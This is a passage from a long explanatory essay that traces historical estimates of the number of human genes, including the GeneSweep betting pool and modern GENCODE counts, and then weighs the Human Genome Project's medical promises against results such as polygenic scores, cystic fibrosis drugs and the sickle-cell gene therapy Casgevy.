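The second source was a set of older experiments that measured how quickly messenger RNA from a cell paired with matching DNA. The more kinds of RNA there are, the longer each takes to pair, so the speed gives a rough count. The textbook *Genes IV* concluded from this work that humans probably had 20,000 to 40,000 genes and certainly no more than 100,000. The next two editions gave that upper limit of 100,000 as the estimate.

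### Estimates from samples of the genome

In the 1990s researchers began to count things that usually accompany genes in part of the genome, then scale up. Dunham's review covers the main attempts:

| Date | Method | Estimated genes |
|---|---|---|
| 1993 | CpG islands | 80,000 |
| 1994 | EST clusters | 60,000–70,000 |
| 1999–2000 | Finished chromosomes 22 and 21 | 40,000–45,000 |
| May 2000 | Gene-finding programs (the company DoubleTwist) | 65,000, plus 40,000 possible |
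| June 2000 | Gene-finding programs (Ensembl, a public database) | 38,000 |
| 2000 | EST clusters (Liang and colleagues) | 120,000 |
| 2000 | EST clusters (Ewing and Green) | 35,000 |
| 2000 | Comparison with a pufferfish | 28,000–34,000 |
| 2000 | Chromosomes 21 and 22, revised by Dunham | 30,000–39,000 |

Francisco Antequera and Adrian Bird used the number of CpG islands in the genome to estimate that humans have 80,000 genes. CpG islands are stretches of about 1,000 bases where a C followed by a G is common. The pair is rare in most human DNA, but many genes begin in an island. They cut DNA with an enzyme that cuts the islands more often than other DNA, measured how much DNA it released, and calculated that the genome had 45,000 islands. About 56 percent of known genes had an island, so they divided 45,000 by 0.56 to get 80,000.

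The method counts one gene for every island, but some islands belong to repeats or to pseudogenes, which are disabled copies of genes, and some genes appear to have more than one island. Brent Ewing and Philip Green also questioned the corrections that Antequera and Bird had applied to their measurements. The company Incyte used the same approach with its own count of 75,000 islands and estimated more than 140,000 genes, but it never published the data.

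**EST clusters.** Researchers use computers to group overlapping ESTs into clusters, ideally one for each gene. To get from clusters to genes, they can use the method by which ecologists count fish in a lake. They take a representative set of N₁ known genes and see how many of their N₂ clusters match it. If M₂ clusters match, the total number of genes is

G = N₁ × N₂ ÷ M₂.

Dunham applied this method to chromosome 22, where his group had identified 551 genes. Of Ewing and Green's 43,278 clusters, 848 matched the chromosome, which gives 551 × 43,278 ÷ 848, or about 28,000 genes in the whole genome.

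A gene whose reads fall into three separate clusters adds three to N₂, but genes like it also inflate M₂, so the two errors roughly cancel in the formula. Contamination still makes the estimate too high, because stray pieces of genomic DNA form clusters that match no known gene and so raise N₂ alone. The 1994 estimate was probably inflated in this way, because it included ESTs that overlapped with nothing else.

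The two estimates from 2000 are harder to reconcile. Both groups started with more than a million ESTs and carefully removed contaminated ones, yet Liang's group found over three times as many genes as Ewing and Green. Ewing and Green's clusters matched 81 percent of their test genes, while Liang's matched only 55 percent of a larger test set. A lower match rate implies that more genes are still missing, but this difference would raise the estimate by only about half. Dunham suspected that Liang's group, which used a different calculation, had underestimated how often several clusters came from one gene.

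The finished chromosomes 21 and 22 are almost the same length, but chromosome 22 has far more genes. Scaling up from chromosome 22 alone gives an estimate of 49,500 genes for the whole genome, while scaling up from chromosome 21 alone gives 17,000. Together they give 33,500, though nobody knew how typical the pair was.

Dunham's group also searched chromosome 22 again, using new data, for genes the first search had missed. It found only 17 more, and some of the genes counted earlier turned out to be fragments of a single gene. If humans had 100,000 genes, the group should have found many more.

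**Pufferfish.** Hugues Roest Crollius and his colleagues at Genoscope, the French sequencing centre, compared human DNA with sequence from *Tetraodon nigroviridis*, a pufferfish with an unusually small genome. The two species have evolved separately for so long that little except coding sequence still matches. The group tuned its search on known genes until no matches fell in introns, and found between 2.58 and 3.18 matches per gene. It then found 42,066 matches in the 42.4 percent of the human genome available. On chromosome 22, 89 percent of matches were in genes and the rest in pseudogenes. For the whole genome, that makes

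42,066 ÷ 0.424 × 0.89 ≈ 88,300 matches in genes,

and dividing by 3.18 or 2.58 gives about 28,000 or 34,000 genes.

This was the lowest of the published estimates and the closest to the modern count, though still at least 40 percent too high. The estimate depended heavily on the test genes. If those had fewer matches than human genes typically do, the division would give too high a gene count.

### The GeneSweep wager

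Roest Crollius presented the pufferfish result at Cold Spring Harbor in May 2000. Ewan Birney, who worked on the Ensembl database, remembered thinking, "This guy's mad!" At the same meeting Birney opened a betting book, which became known as GeneSweep, on the number of human genes.

Each person could place one bet a year, handwritten in a notebook at the laboratory. A bet cost $1 in 2000 and $20 by the end, because later bettors had more data. Only protein-coding genes counted. According to UCT News' *Gene fever sweeping the world* (2003), the rules excluded mitochondrial genes, which lie outside the chromosomes, and "selfish" genes. Birney kept adding footnotes as bettors asked him about borderline cases.

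The first 228 bets averaged 62,598 genes, according to the Foresight Institute's *gene scientists bet on size of human genome*. By the end there were more than 460 bets, and the highest exceeded 200,000. Birney later said that many people had reasoned that humans must need more genes than the roundworm, which had nearly 20,000 and only a small, fixed number of cells. John Quackenbush, a member of Liang's group, bet on 118,253 and said the number was "guaranteed to be absolutely wrong". Dunham bet on 40,000.

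The rules required a winner in 2003, but by then nobody had a final count. Birney considered extending the contest for five years, but David Stewart of Cold Spring Harbor held him to the rules. Birney used Ensembl's total at the time, 24,847. Lee Rowen of the Institute for Systems Biology won half of the $1,200 pot with a bet of 25,947. Olivier Jaillon, who had bet 26,500, and Paul Dear, who had bet 27,462, shared the rest.

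Rowen's bet was the lowest in the book, so she would have won with any count below about 26,200. This made it safe to pay her before the counting was finished. All the bettors, including Rowen, had guessed too high.

Two of the three winners had a connection with the pufferfish work. Jaillon was at Genoscope, and Rowen partly credited her bet to Jean Weissenbach, also of Genoscope, who thought the usual estimates were too high. Her own centre had also spent a long time sequencing *NRXN3*, a gene on chromosome 14 that turned out to be about 1.8 million bases long. This led her to look for other very long genes, and she concluded that the average gene was longer than people thought, which left room for fewer genes. Others could easily miss this because the draft sequence was in such short pieces.

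In August 2003, a news article in *Science* described how uncertain the count still was. Birney thought 3,000 of the genes might be pseudogenes. GENSCAN, a program that looks for the typical patterns of a gene in raw DNA, predicted 45,000 genes because it included too many false ones. Ensembl's program looked for similarity to known proteins, an approach that tends to miss unfamiliar genes.

### Counts since 2001

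The two teams that published the human genome in 2001 reported far fewer genes than most people had expected. The public consortium reported 31,000 protein-coding genes and Celera reported 26,588 (Salzberg, 2018, *Open questions*). Celera listed about 12,000 more with weak evidence (Pertea, Shumate and colleagues, 2018, *CHESS*). When the consortium published its more complete sequence in 2004, it estimated a total of 24,000, and the Ensembl catalogue it used contained 22,287.

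The estimate kept falling as researchers checked individual genes. In 2007 Michele Clamp and her colleagues found that most of the listed genes with no known relatives looked more like non-coding RNA than real coding sequence, and put the total at 20,500. In 2014 a Spanish group looked for the proteins that the listed genes should produce. It flagged 2,001 genes as doubtful, partly because laboratories had detected almost no protein from genes like these, and suggested the true number might be about 19,000. Curators later withdrew or reclassified 908 of the flagged genes.

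GENCODE (2026), a catalogue that combines Ensembl's automatic predictions with manual checking, published its release 50 in June 2026. Its entries add up as follows:

| Type of entry | Number |
|---|---|
| Protein-coding genes | 19,442 |
| Long non-coding RNA genes | 35,885 |
| Small non-coding RNA genes | 7,608 |
| Pseudogenes | 14,702 |
| Readthrough genes | 665 |
| Segments of immune genes | 412 |
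| Artifacts | 19 |
| Total "genes" | 78,733 |

### What counts as a gene

This table could fairly support a count of 19,442, about 63,000, or 78,733 human genes. Salzberg's working definition would support the figure of about 63,000 if every entry had a function. He defines a gene as any interval of DNA that a cell copies into a functional RNA, or into an RNA from which it makes a functional protein. He counts all versions of a product made from one place in the genome as one gene and excludes pseudogenes.

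Even the number of protein-coding genes depends on a few conventions. Cells sometimes copy two neighbouring genes into one long RNA, and curators have listed some of these "readthrough" products as separate genes. Immune cells build antibody genes by joining segments of DNA, each of which codes for only part of a protein. If GENCODE counted both groups as coding genes, its total would be 20,519.

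Maquedano, Cerdán-Vélez and Tress (2025), in *The state of the human coding gene catalogues*, compared 2024 versions of the three main lists. RefSeq, an American catalogue, had 19,950 coding genes, Ensembl/GENCODE had 20,444, and the protein database UniProtKB had 20,484. All three included the same 19,268 genes, while another 2,603 appeared in only one or two. These 2,603 included 669 readthrough genes, 484 possible pseudogenes and 429 immune segments. So the drop from 20,444 in the older GENCODE version to 19,442 in 2026 is mostly due to a change in which genes the headline total includes.

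Other disagreements are about biology. *HIGD2B* is a copy of an older gene, and all three lists include it. Its coding sequence is intact and the testis makes plenty of RNA from it, but nobody has found the protein, and in many monkeys the gene is clearly broken. Maquedano and colleagues think it is a pseudogene in humans too, but they can't prove this because no experiment can show that a sequence never makes a protein. They expect the final number to be close to 19,000.

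Non-coding genes are much harder to count. The public consortium listed only 706 in 2001. Since 2008 laboratories have been able to sequence RNA in bulk, and they have found tens of thousands of RNAs that don't code for protein, many of them rare. In *The status of the human gene catalogue*, Amaral, Carbonell-Sala and colleagues (2023) accept an RNA as a gene product only if it has a function in the cell or the body, but they write that in practice most catalogues list the RNAs first and leave their functions for later. The catalogues overlap rather little. RNAcentral (2025), which groups RNAs into genes with a machine-learning model, lists 103,814 human non-coding genes, more than twice GENCODE's number. The blog Sandwalk (2025) criticised a research paper for citing GENCODE's number of long non-coding genes without mentioning that it is controversial.

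Better data could make it harder to count genes, because overlapping RNAs are usually assigned to the same gene. With enough sequencing, researchers may find readthrough RNAs that connect nearly every pair of neighbouring genes. Amaral and colleagues point out that each chromosome would then consist of a single "super gene".

### How much the count explained

The fall in the estimated number of human genes from 100,000 to 20,000 is good evidence for discovery science in one respect. Studying one gene at a time reveals almost nothing about the total, so ordinary research could have left the old figure in textbooks for decades. Birney drew a similar lesson from GeneSweep, saying that without data scientists "revert to gossip and speculation".

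But no one had ever tested and confirmed the old figure of 100,000 as a hypothesis, and the RNA experiments behind it had pointed to 20,000 to 40,000 genes. By the summer of 2000, researchers already had strong evidence that 100,000 was too high without a complete human genome. The evidence came from two chromosomes that made up 2.2 percent of the human genome and from a third of a fish's genome. The full sequence was more useful for settling disputes such as the one between Liang's group and Ewing and Green, whose large EST collections had produced opposite answers. To lower the count from 31,000 to below 20,000, researchers then had to test, for each of thousands of sequences, the specific claim that it makes a protein.

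The low count also explained little about how humans develop, though it ruled out the idea that a more complicated animal must have many more genes than a worm. The usual explanation for the added complexity is alternative splicing, in which a cell joins different exons of the same gene to make different proteins. Rowen and Dunham had both considered this before the count was known. *The GNAS Locus*, a 2007 review of a gene with several products, suggested that the number of human proteins might match or exceed the old estimates of the number of genes.

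Alternative splicing is common and may affect as many as 95 percent of human genes. GENCODE now lists 172,117 different protein sequences, almost nine per coding gene, but many of these may result from splicing errors. Maquedano and colleagues cite evidence that natural selection has preserved the exons in each gene's main version but generally not those found only in alternative versions. The list is also unstable. Between releases 48 and 50, the number of protein-coding transcripts rose from about 90,000 to 278,000, while the number of coding genes changed by seven.

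Regulation is a better-supported part of the answer, because researchers have shown how changes in particular control sequences, such as the one that switches on *Sonic hedgehog* in the limb, affect the body. Amaral and colleagues estimate that there are hundreds of thousands of regulatory elements. Laboratories have had to determine by experiment what these elements do, and they have yet to do so for most of them.

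## Medical promises and medical results

Congress paid for the genome project mainly because its supporters promised better medicine. Several of them named diseases or gave dates, so their promises can be compared with what happened.

### What the supporters promised

The National Research Council committee wrote in 1988 that a special effort to map and sequence the human genome over the next two decades would greatly speed up medical progress. It thought that finding the genes that control cell growth would probably lead to better cancer tests and "new approaches to the control of cancer". It also expected new insights into Alzheimer's disease and manic-depressive illness, now called bipolar disorder. It did not promise cures, and it warned that even a complete sequence would not by itself explain human biology.

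The most detailed promise came from Collins (1999), in *Medical and Societal Consequences of the Human Genome Project*, a lecture to Massachusetts doctors. He described an imaginary patient in 2010 called John, a 23-year-old smoker with high cholesterol whose father had died at 48. John gives a cheek swab for 15 genetic tests, and a week later he learns his risks:

| Disease | Genes tested | John's risk compared with average | John's lifetime risk |
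|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 3 | 0.4 times | 7% |
| Alzheimer's disease | 3 | 0.3 times | 10% |
| Coronary artery disease | 2 | 2.5 times | 70% |
| Colon cancer | 2 | 4 times | 23% |
| Lung cancer | 1 | 6 times | 40% |

John's doctor brings his heart risk down to normal by prescribing drugs chosen to suit his genes. John also plans yearly colonoscopies from age 45, and he decides to give up smoking because of the news about lung cancer. Collins marked three of the genes as hypothetical. He was more careful about new treatments, which he said would generally need "many more years of intensive research".

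In February 2001, Collins and McKusick predicted in *Implications of the Human Genome Project for Medical Science* that genetic tests for disease risk and drug response would enter mainstream medicine "in the next decade or so".

Politicians and company heads went further. At the June 2000 announcement, transcribed in the White House's *Remarks by the President, Prime Minister Tony Blair of England (via satellite)* (2000), President Clinton predicted a revolution in "the diagnosis, prevention and treatment of most, if not all, human diseases". He said that in coming years doctors would increasingly be able to cure Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer "by attacking their genetic roots". Craig Venter thought the research might reduce cancer deaths "to zero during our lifetimes". Two days later, in *The President's News Conference* (Public Papers of the Presidents, 2000), Clinton said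 the research promised to "eradicate once incurable diseases".

| Promise | Due | Result at that date | Result by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better cancer tests and new approaches to treatment (1988) | About 2008 | Kept for some cancers | Kept for many more |
| New insights into Alzheimer's (1988) | About 2008 | Kept: several genes known | Drugs that slow the disease modestly |
| New insights into manic-depressive illness (1988) | About 2008 | First reliable variants, with tiny effects | About 300 regions of the genome, but no new drug from them |
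| A panel of risk tests in ordinary practice (1999) | 2010 | Not kept | Possible for some diseases, but not routine |
| Genetic prediction in the medical mainstream (2001) | About 2011 | Not kept | Partly kept, mostly for rare high-risk genes and some drugs |
| Cures for Alzheimer's, Parkinson's, diabetes and cancer (2000) | "In coming years" | No date to judge by | Not kept, except for some cancers |
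| Possibly no cancer deaths (2000) | "During our lifetimes" | Not yet due | About 1,700 deaths a day in the United States |

The 1988 promises did best, partly because they were so modest. But one of the committee's examples was a 1987 study that linked manic-depressive illness in an Amish family to chromosome 11. The link disappeared in 1989, after two more relatives had fallen ill and researchers had added others to the study.

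Venter said only that zero cancer deaths was possible. The age-adjusted US cancer death rate has fallen by about a third since 1991, but much of that decline is due to people quitting smoking.

### Diagnosing inherited disorders

The clearest medical success is in disorders caused by a fault in a single gene. In 1988 geneticists knew the gene for fewer than 90 of them. The standard catalogue, Online Mendelian Inheritance in Man, now lists a genetic cause for more than 6,000, although some of the growth comes from splitting old diagnoses into finer ones.

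The project first helped medical research through its maps. Collins gave the example of a rare inherited form of Parkinson's disease. By studying families, researchers traced the cause to a region of chromosome 4 that contained about 100 genes. One of those genes was already known to make alpha-synuclein, a protein that collects in the brains of people with Alzheimer's. Patients with Parkinson's have similar deposits, so the researchers suspected that gene, and within a few months they had found the mutation. They used the map to narrow the search to about 100 genes, and earlier hypothesis-driven work on the protein to pick out the right one.

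Cheap sequencing later made it possible to search all of a patient's genes for a fault. In 2013 a laboratory at Baylor College of Medicine reported on the first 250 patients whose exomes it had sequenced for their doctors, most of them children with neurological problems. It found the cause in 62, or 25 percent. In a much larger British and Irish study of 13,449 children with severe developmental disorders, published in 2023, about 41 percent received a diagnosis. Many of these families had already been through years of inconclusive tests.

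A diagnosis can end that search and let parents learn the risk that their next child will have the same disease, but it often does little for the patient's health. In a British pilot study of whole-genome sequencing, published in 2021, about a quarter of the diagnoses immediately affected treatment or other care. By a common estimate, only about one rare disease in 20 has an approved treatment.

### Common diseases and small risks

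John's five diseases are common, and single genes cause only a small share of cases. Collins knew that the methods for studying single-gene disorders would not work well for these diseases. He wanted a dense catalogue of common genetic variants so that researchers could compare patients with healthy people across the whole genome. The genome project and a successor, the International HapMap Project, produced the catalogue, and by 2007 researchers were using it for genome-wide association studies (GWAS).

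The studies found many variants, but most of them hardly change a person's risk. If 10 percent of people get a disease, the odds of getting it are 0.111. A variant that multiplies the odds by 1.1, a typical result, raises them to 0.122, which gives the carrier a risk of 10.9 percent.

Collins had imagined a single gene that made lung cancer six times as likely. The best-established common variants for lung cancer, which three groups reported in 2008, raise the odds by about 30 percent per copy. They lie among genes for nicotine receptors and seem to act partly by making people smoke more.

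In 2010, Nina Paynter and her colleagues combined 101 genetic variants into a score and tested how well it predicted heart disease in about 19,000 American women followed for 12 years. After they allowed for the usual risk factors, such as blood pressure and cholesterol, the score added nothing useful to the prediction, and asking about family history worked better.

John could also have bought a test by post in 2010, but different companies might have given him different answers. In 2009, Venter and his colleagues sent samples from five people to two companies. The companies agreed on half or fewer of the predictions for seven of the 13 diseases studied.

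Prediction improved when researchers stopped looking only at the strongest variants. A polygenic score adds up very small effects from all over the genome:

score = β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₙxₙ,

where xᵢ is the number of copies of variant i that a person has (0, 1 or 2) and βᵢ is the variant's estimated effect. In 2018 Amit Khera and his colleagues published a score for coronary artery disease that used 6.6 million variants. In a large British sample, the 8 percent of people with the highest scores had at least three times the risk of everyone else.

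Eight years after John's appointment, researchers could identify people with about as much extra heart risk as Collins had given him. They needed millions of variants rather than the two genes Collins had used. The scores also work much less well for people without European ancestry, because most study volunteers were of European descent. The variants found in a 2022 study of height in 5.4 million people accounted for about 40 percent of the variation in height among people of European ancestry, but only 10 to 20 percent among others.

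It is less clear whether knowing the score helps patients. In a trial at the Mayo Clinic, published in 2016, doctors told about half of 203 participants their genetic risk of heart disease as well as their ordinary risk. Six months later, this group's LDL cholesterol averaged about 97 milligrams per decilitre, compared with 106 for the others, mainly because more of the group had started statins. But it was probably wishful thinking that John would decide to stop smoking. A review published the same year pooled the trials in which smokers learned their genetic risk and found no sign that it helped them quit.

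Collins's forecast about matching drugs to genes also came true only in part. He cited a study in which a variant of the *CETP* gene affected how well men responded to the statin pravastatin, but a pooled analysis in 2005 found no such effect. Genetic testing has helped with other drugs. Since 2008 doctors have routinely tested patients for an immune-gene variant before prescribing the HIV drug abacavir, which practically eliminates a dangerous allergic reaction. In a European trial published in 2023, doctors used a panel of 12 genes to adjust prescriptions. Among patients with a relevant variant, 21 percent of those treated this way had significant side effects, compared with 28 percent of those who received ordinary care.

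### Drugs and genetic evidence

A drug can have a large effect even if common variants near the gene for its target have only small effects on risk. Variants near *HMGCR*, the gene for the enzyme that statins block, change cholesterol levels only slightly, while statins lower them substantially. This can happen because a drug can block most of a protein's activity, while a variant may change the amount of the protein by only a few percent. Defenders of GWAS often make this argument, and systematic evidence now supports it.

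Only about 10 percent of the drugs that enter clinical trials ever win approval. Minikel, Painter and colleagues (2024), in *Refining the impact of genetic evidence on clinical success*, asked whether drugs do better when human genetics links their target to the disease. They took 29,476 pairs of a drug target and a disease from a commercial database of drug programmes. They counted a pair as having genetic support if a mutation or variant in the target's gene was associated with the same disease or a very similar trait. Of all the pairs, 2,166 had such support. They then calculated

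relative success = (success rate with genetic support) ÷ (success rate without it).

Drug programmes with genetic support were 2.6 times as likely as those without it to get from the first trials in people to approval. If about 5 percent of programmes have genetic support and 10 percent succeed overall, about 24 percent succeed with support and 9 percent without, so about three-quarters of programmes with genetic support still fail.

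The ratio was highest, at 3.7, for genes that cause single-gene disorders, and it was above 2 for genes identified through GWAS. Variants with small effects were as useful a guide as those with larger effects. King, Davis and Degner (2019) had also found, in *Are drug targets with genetic support twice as likely to be approved?*, that genetic support more than doubled the chance of approval when the responsible gene was clear.

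These results do not mean that genetics led to the successful drugs, because researchers usually discovered the genetic support after the drug programme had begun. For example, *Translating genome-wide association studies at multiple scales* notes that GWAS identified the targets of statins and two older types of diabetes drug after doctors had been prescribing them for years. A successful drug may also encourage geneticists to study its target, but this is unlikely to explain the whole result, because a GWAS scans every gene regardless of drug companies' work. *Human genetics as a model for target validation* makes this point about the original 2015 study, in which the ratio was 1.8 for GWAS evidence alone. King and colleagues tested the prediction on later drug trials and found that it held for single-gene disorders.

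(Outsiders have had trouble checking the figure of 2.6, according to *ct-validation*, because it depends on proprietary data.)

Some claims about genetics and new drugs are even easier to overstate. *Simplifying causal gene identification in GWAS loci* cites a finding that 63 percent of the drugs approved in the United States from 2013 to 2022 had human genetic support. The 2015 study put the share among approved drugs at 8.2 percent. Geneticists made many more discoveries in between, but such a large gap probably also reflects looser criteria for genetic support.

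A company that starts from a list of GWAS genes still faces long odds. Minikel and colleagues looked at type 2 diabetes, where recent studies had increased the number of associated genes from 217 to 862:

| Evidence linking the gene to type 2 diabetes | Genes | Targets of approved drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Causes a related single-gene disorder | 19 | 4 (21%) |
| GWAS before 2020 only | 217 | 1 (0.5%) |
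| GWAS since 2020 | 645 | 2 (0.3%) |

Lists like these are long for most diseases. *The Human Pleiotropic Map of GWAS Associations and Therapeutic Implications* combined more than 100,000 analyses and linked 78 percent of all protein-coding genes to at least one trait. Most of the variants are non-coding, so researchers have to work out which nearby gene each one affects. *Benchmarking genome-wide association study causal gene prioritization for drug discovery* compared ways of doing this and found that two sophisticated methods were no better at picking out future drug targets than choosing the nearest gene.

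The best-known drugs that began with genetics lower cholesterol. In 2003 French researchers traced very high cholesterol in a few families to mutations in the gene *PCSK9* that made its protein more active. Jonathan Cohen and Helen Hobbs in Dallas reasoned that people with a broken copy of the gene should have low cholesterol. They sequenced it in people with low levels and found broken copies in some of them. In a follow-up study of Black Americans, those with a broken copy had 88 percent less coronary disease. Drugs that block the protein reached the market in 2015. The genome project's maps and sequence made the French discovery much easier, while the Dallas study was a textbook test of a hypothesis.

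### Cystic fibrosis

People with cystic fibrosis produce thick mucus that clogs their lungs and leads to repeated infections. The disease is recessive, so patients inherit a faulty copy of the same gene from each parent. In 1985 geneticists traced the gene to chromosome 7 by studying families.

Lap-Chee Tsui and Jack Riordan in Toronto, working with Francis Collins in Michigan, had no ordered clones to consult when they searched for the cystic fibrosis gene. They had to move along the chromosome piece by piece, using the end of one clone to find the next that overlapped it. To save time, they also used Collins's method for jumping over long stretches. They found the gene, now called *CFTR*, in 1989. The most common mutation, present in about 70 percent of the faulty copies, removes three bases from the gene and therefore one amino acid from the protein.

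The genome project officially began the following year, so it did not contribute to this discovery. Its later maps might have shortened the search from four years to weeks or months.

Treatment for cystic fibrosis took much longer. Several groups tried to deliver a working copy of the gene to patients' lungs in the 1990s, without lasting success. In his 1999 lecture, Collins mentioned trials of sodium phenylbutyrate, an existing drug that seemed to help more of the protein reach the cell surface, but the drug never became a treatment for the disease. Other researchers established that the protein is a channel that lets chloride out of cells, and that different mutations damage it in different ways. Some stop the channel from opening properly, while the most common one makes the protein misfold, so the cell destroys most of it.

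From about 2000 the Cystic Fibrosis Foundation, a patients' charity, paid a small company that Vertex Pharmaceuticals soon bought to look for drugs that would repair the protein. The company grew cells with a mutant channel, added a dye that glowed differently when the channel worked, and had robots test more than 200,000 chemicals. This led to ivacaftor, which helps the channel open. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 2012 for the approximately 4 percent of patients who have a particular mutation. In a trial, it increased the amount of air patients could blow out in one second by about 10 percent of the normal amount.

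In 2019 the FDA approved a combination of ivacaftor with two drugs that help the protein fold. It was suitable for around 90 percent of patients and improved the same measure by about 14 points.

A drug for most cystic fibrosis patients came 34 years after the disease was first linked to chromosome 7. Better maps could have saved at most the first four of those years. Cheaper sequencing has since helped doctors identify patients' mutations and therefore which drugs are likely to work, but the genome project contributed very little to the drugs themselves.

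### Sickle-cell disease

Biologists have known since the 1950s that sickle-cell disease results from a change of one amino acid in haemoglobin, the protein that carries oxygen in red blood cells. The altered haemoglobin sticks together and bends the cells into a sickle shape. These cells block small blood vessels, which causes severe pain and organ damage. In 1990 John Byers used this disease to argue that knowing a gene does not produce a cure.

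A fetus makes a form of haemoglobin that the sickle mutation does not affect, and the body largely switches to the adult form after birth. Doctors knew that sickle-cell disease is usually mild in people who keep making a lot of the fetal form. A drug that reversed the switch should therefore help, but researchers who had studied the haemoglobin genes for decades could not find what controlled it. According to Harvard Medical School, where Stuart Orkin led one of these groups, progress had stalled.

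Swee Lay Thein, then working in London, had studied families and twins and concluded that people inherited the tendency to make fetal haemoglobin separately from the adult haemoglobin gene, as she later told Scientific American. In 2007 her group published a genome-wide association study (GWAS). It used only 179 people from a British twin registry, chosen from the 5 percent with the most and the 5 percent with the fewest blood cells containing fetal haemoglobin. Three regions of the genome stood out, two of which researchers already suspected. *Genomic approaches to identifying targets for treating β hemoglobinopathies* describes the third, around the gene *BCL11A* on chromosome 2, as "totally unexpected".

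Biologists had studied *BCL11A* for its role in the development of the brain and certain immune cells, as *The genetics of human hematopoiesis and its disruption in disease* explains, but nobody had connected it with haemoglobin. A group in Sardinia led by Antonio Cao found the same region independently. According to Endpoints News' *How one lab's decadeslong search for the 'holy grail' of sickle cell*, the *New England Journal of Medicine* rejected the Sardinian group's paper and asked for confirmation in a second group of people, then rejected it again after Cao's and Orkin's groups had supplied that confirmation.

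The association gave Orkin's laboratory a specific hypothesis to test. In 2008 Vijay Sankaran, Orkin and their colleagues reduced the amount of BCL11A protein in human blood-forming cells, and the cells made more fetal haemoglobin. In 2011 the laboratory corrected sickle-cell disease in mice by removing the BCL11A gene from their red-cell precursors.

A treatment couldn't destroy *BCL11A* in every blood-forming cell, because immune cells need it. In 2013 the laboratory showed that the variants identified by the GWAS lie in a switch inside one of the gene's introns, and that this switch works in red-cell precursors but not in those immune cells. The treatment now called Casgevy cuts the switch with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool that other scientists developed from a bacterial defence against viruses. Doctors remove a patient's blood-forming cells, edit them in a laboratory, use high-dose chemotherapy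 to kill the cells that remain in the bone marrow, and return the edited ones.

The FDA approved Casgevy for sickle cell disease on 8 December 2023 (Chamberlain 2023, *U.S.-First Gene Therapies for Sickle Cell Disease Approved by FDA*). According to the FDA, 29 of the 31 patients followed for long enough went at least a year without a severe pain crisis. The treatment leaves the sickle mutation unchanged, so Byers was right that knowing the faulty gene was not enough. Researchers needed to find a different gene, which they did by scanning the genome without a candidate gene in mind.

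This discovery depended on the genome project. The GWAS used a chip that tests known common variants, and researchers needed the reference sequence to see which genes were nearby. Approval came 16 years after the GWAS, compared with 23 years from the discovery of the cystic fibrosis gene to the first drug based on it.

Two facts weaken this story as evidence for the value of GWAS. First, fetal haemoglobin is a very unusual trait, because variants in just three regions account for up to half of its inherited variation, according to *The Journey of Gene Therapy in Sickle Cell Disease*. This is why 179 people were enough. Second, the FDA approved another gene therapy, Lyfgenia, on the same day as Casgevy, and Lyfgenia does not use *BCL11A*. It adds a gene for a modified adult haemoglobin that resists sickling. Scientists designed this haemoglobin from knowledge of the haemoglobin genes that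 mostly predates the project. In Lyfgenia's trial, 28 of 32 patients had no crises between 6 and 18 months after treatment. Some patients developed blood cancer, and the label carries a warning about it. So patients would probably have had a gene therapy for sickle-cell disease in 2023 even if nobody had run a GWAS, though perhaps a more dangerous one.

### Whether the promises were false or early

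By 2010 many commentators had noticed that medicine had changed little. James Evans, a geneticist at the University of North Carolina, and three colleagues wrote in *Science* in 2011 that geneticists, companies and journalists had inflated a "genomic bubble". They expected genomics to help patients eventually, but worried that exaggerated claims would push untested products into clinics, draw money away from better uses and damage public trust in scientists. They pointed out that smoking, diet and lack of exercise cause a large share of common disease, and that research on changing behaviour received far less attention.

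In *Precision medicine's rosy predictions haven't come true*, Joyner and Paneth (2019) reviewed Collins's lecture 20 years later and concluded that its predictions had not come true. They argue that this is because so many genes affect most common diseases, each so slightly, that a patient's DNA will never predict much more than age, weight and family history do.

Collins replied to the earlier wave of criticism in an interview with Big Think. He conceded that most people had probably seen no obvious change in their care after ten years. But he said that nobody who understood how long it takes to turn a discovery into a treatment could have promised to transform medicine in a year or two, and he hoped that he never had. He is right about treatments, given the warning in his 1999 lecture, but he had been much less cautious about testing and prevention, which John's story was meant to illustrate.

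Eric Lander, one of the leaders of the public project, defended it on similar grounds at its tenth anniversary. He said that antibiotics came about 60 years after the germ theory of disease, and that genomics might be quicker. Figures from Minikel and colleagues lend his argument some support. When a genetic discovery has led to a drug, the first trial has come 13 years later on average, and approval 21 years later. GWAS became common around 2007, so most drugs based on them would not be due until about 2028. However, these averages include only the discoveries that led to drugs, so they can't be used to estimate how many of the others will.

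Collins's forecast about genetic testing was partly premature and partly wrong. Polygenic scores for heart disease can now do roughly what he described. In a reply to his lecture, the Office of Genomics and Disease Prevention at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention warned that this would take longer than he expected, and complained that there was little investment in the studies his scenario would require. UK Biobank, the source of much of the later data, only began recruiting its 500,000 volunteers in 2006. But Collins was wrong to expect that a few common variants would give an ordinary patient four or six times the usual risk of a cancer. Researchers have now studied enough people to have found such variants if they existed.

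Critics can also argue that the benefits would have come without the project. This is close to the truth for cystic fibrosis, and for the many drugs whose genetic support was found only afterwards. It is implausible for rare-disease diagnosis, because a laboratory can't interpret a child's exome without a reference genome. Someone would no doubt have produced a reference eventually, but in 1988 the National Research Council committee expected that this might take more than 20 years without a special effort. Every year of delay would have left thousands of families without a diagnosis.

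The institute that ran the American project became more careful about dates. In its 2011 plan, it said that genomics would not greatly improve the effectiveness of health care until after 2020. In 2020 it published ten "bold predictions" for 2030, including that genomic testing will be as routine as a blood count. Collins and McKusick had promised much the same for about 2011.

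## Uses of the human sequence that nobody planned

In 1988 the National Research Council committee predicted that scientists would find uses for the sequence that were "unforeseen at present", as they had with recombinant DNA, the technique of joining DNA from different sources. This prediction is much harder to check than the committee's medical ones.

A prediction of unplanned uses can hardly fail if it names no use and gives no date, because someone will eventually find a new use for almost anything. The prediction means more if it counts only uses that would work badly or not at all without the human sequence, and that the project's planners did not already have in mind. Whether such uses justify the project is a separate question, since other research has unplanned benefits too.

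### Reading short pieces and counting them

Several of the new uses rely on counting. A laboratory takes a mixture of DNA and reads millions of short pieces at random. A computer matches each piece to the reference genome and counts how many came from each chromosome or gene. The laboratory learns how much of the DNA came from each one without assembling the sample's own sequence.

The pieces can be very short. There are 4^25, or about 10^15, possible sequences of 25 bases, but only about 6 billion places in the genome where one could start, counting both strands of the DNA. Two unrelated places will therefore almost never match by chance. Repeated sequences are the exception, and computers often discard pieces that fit more than one place.

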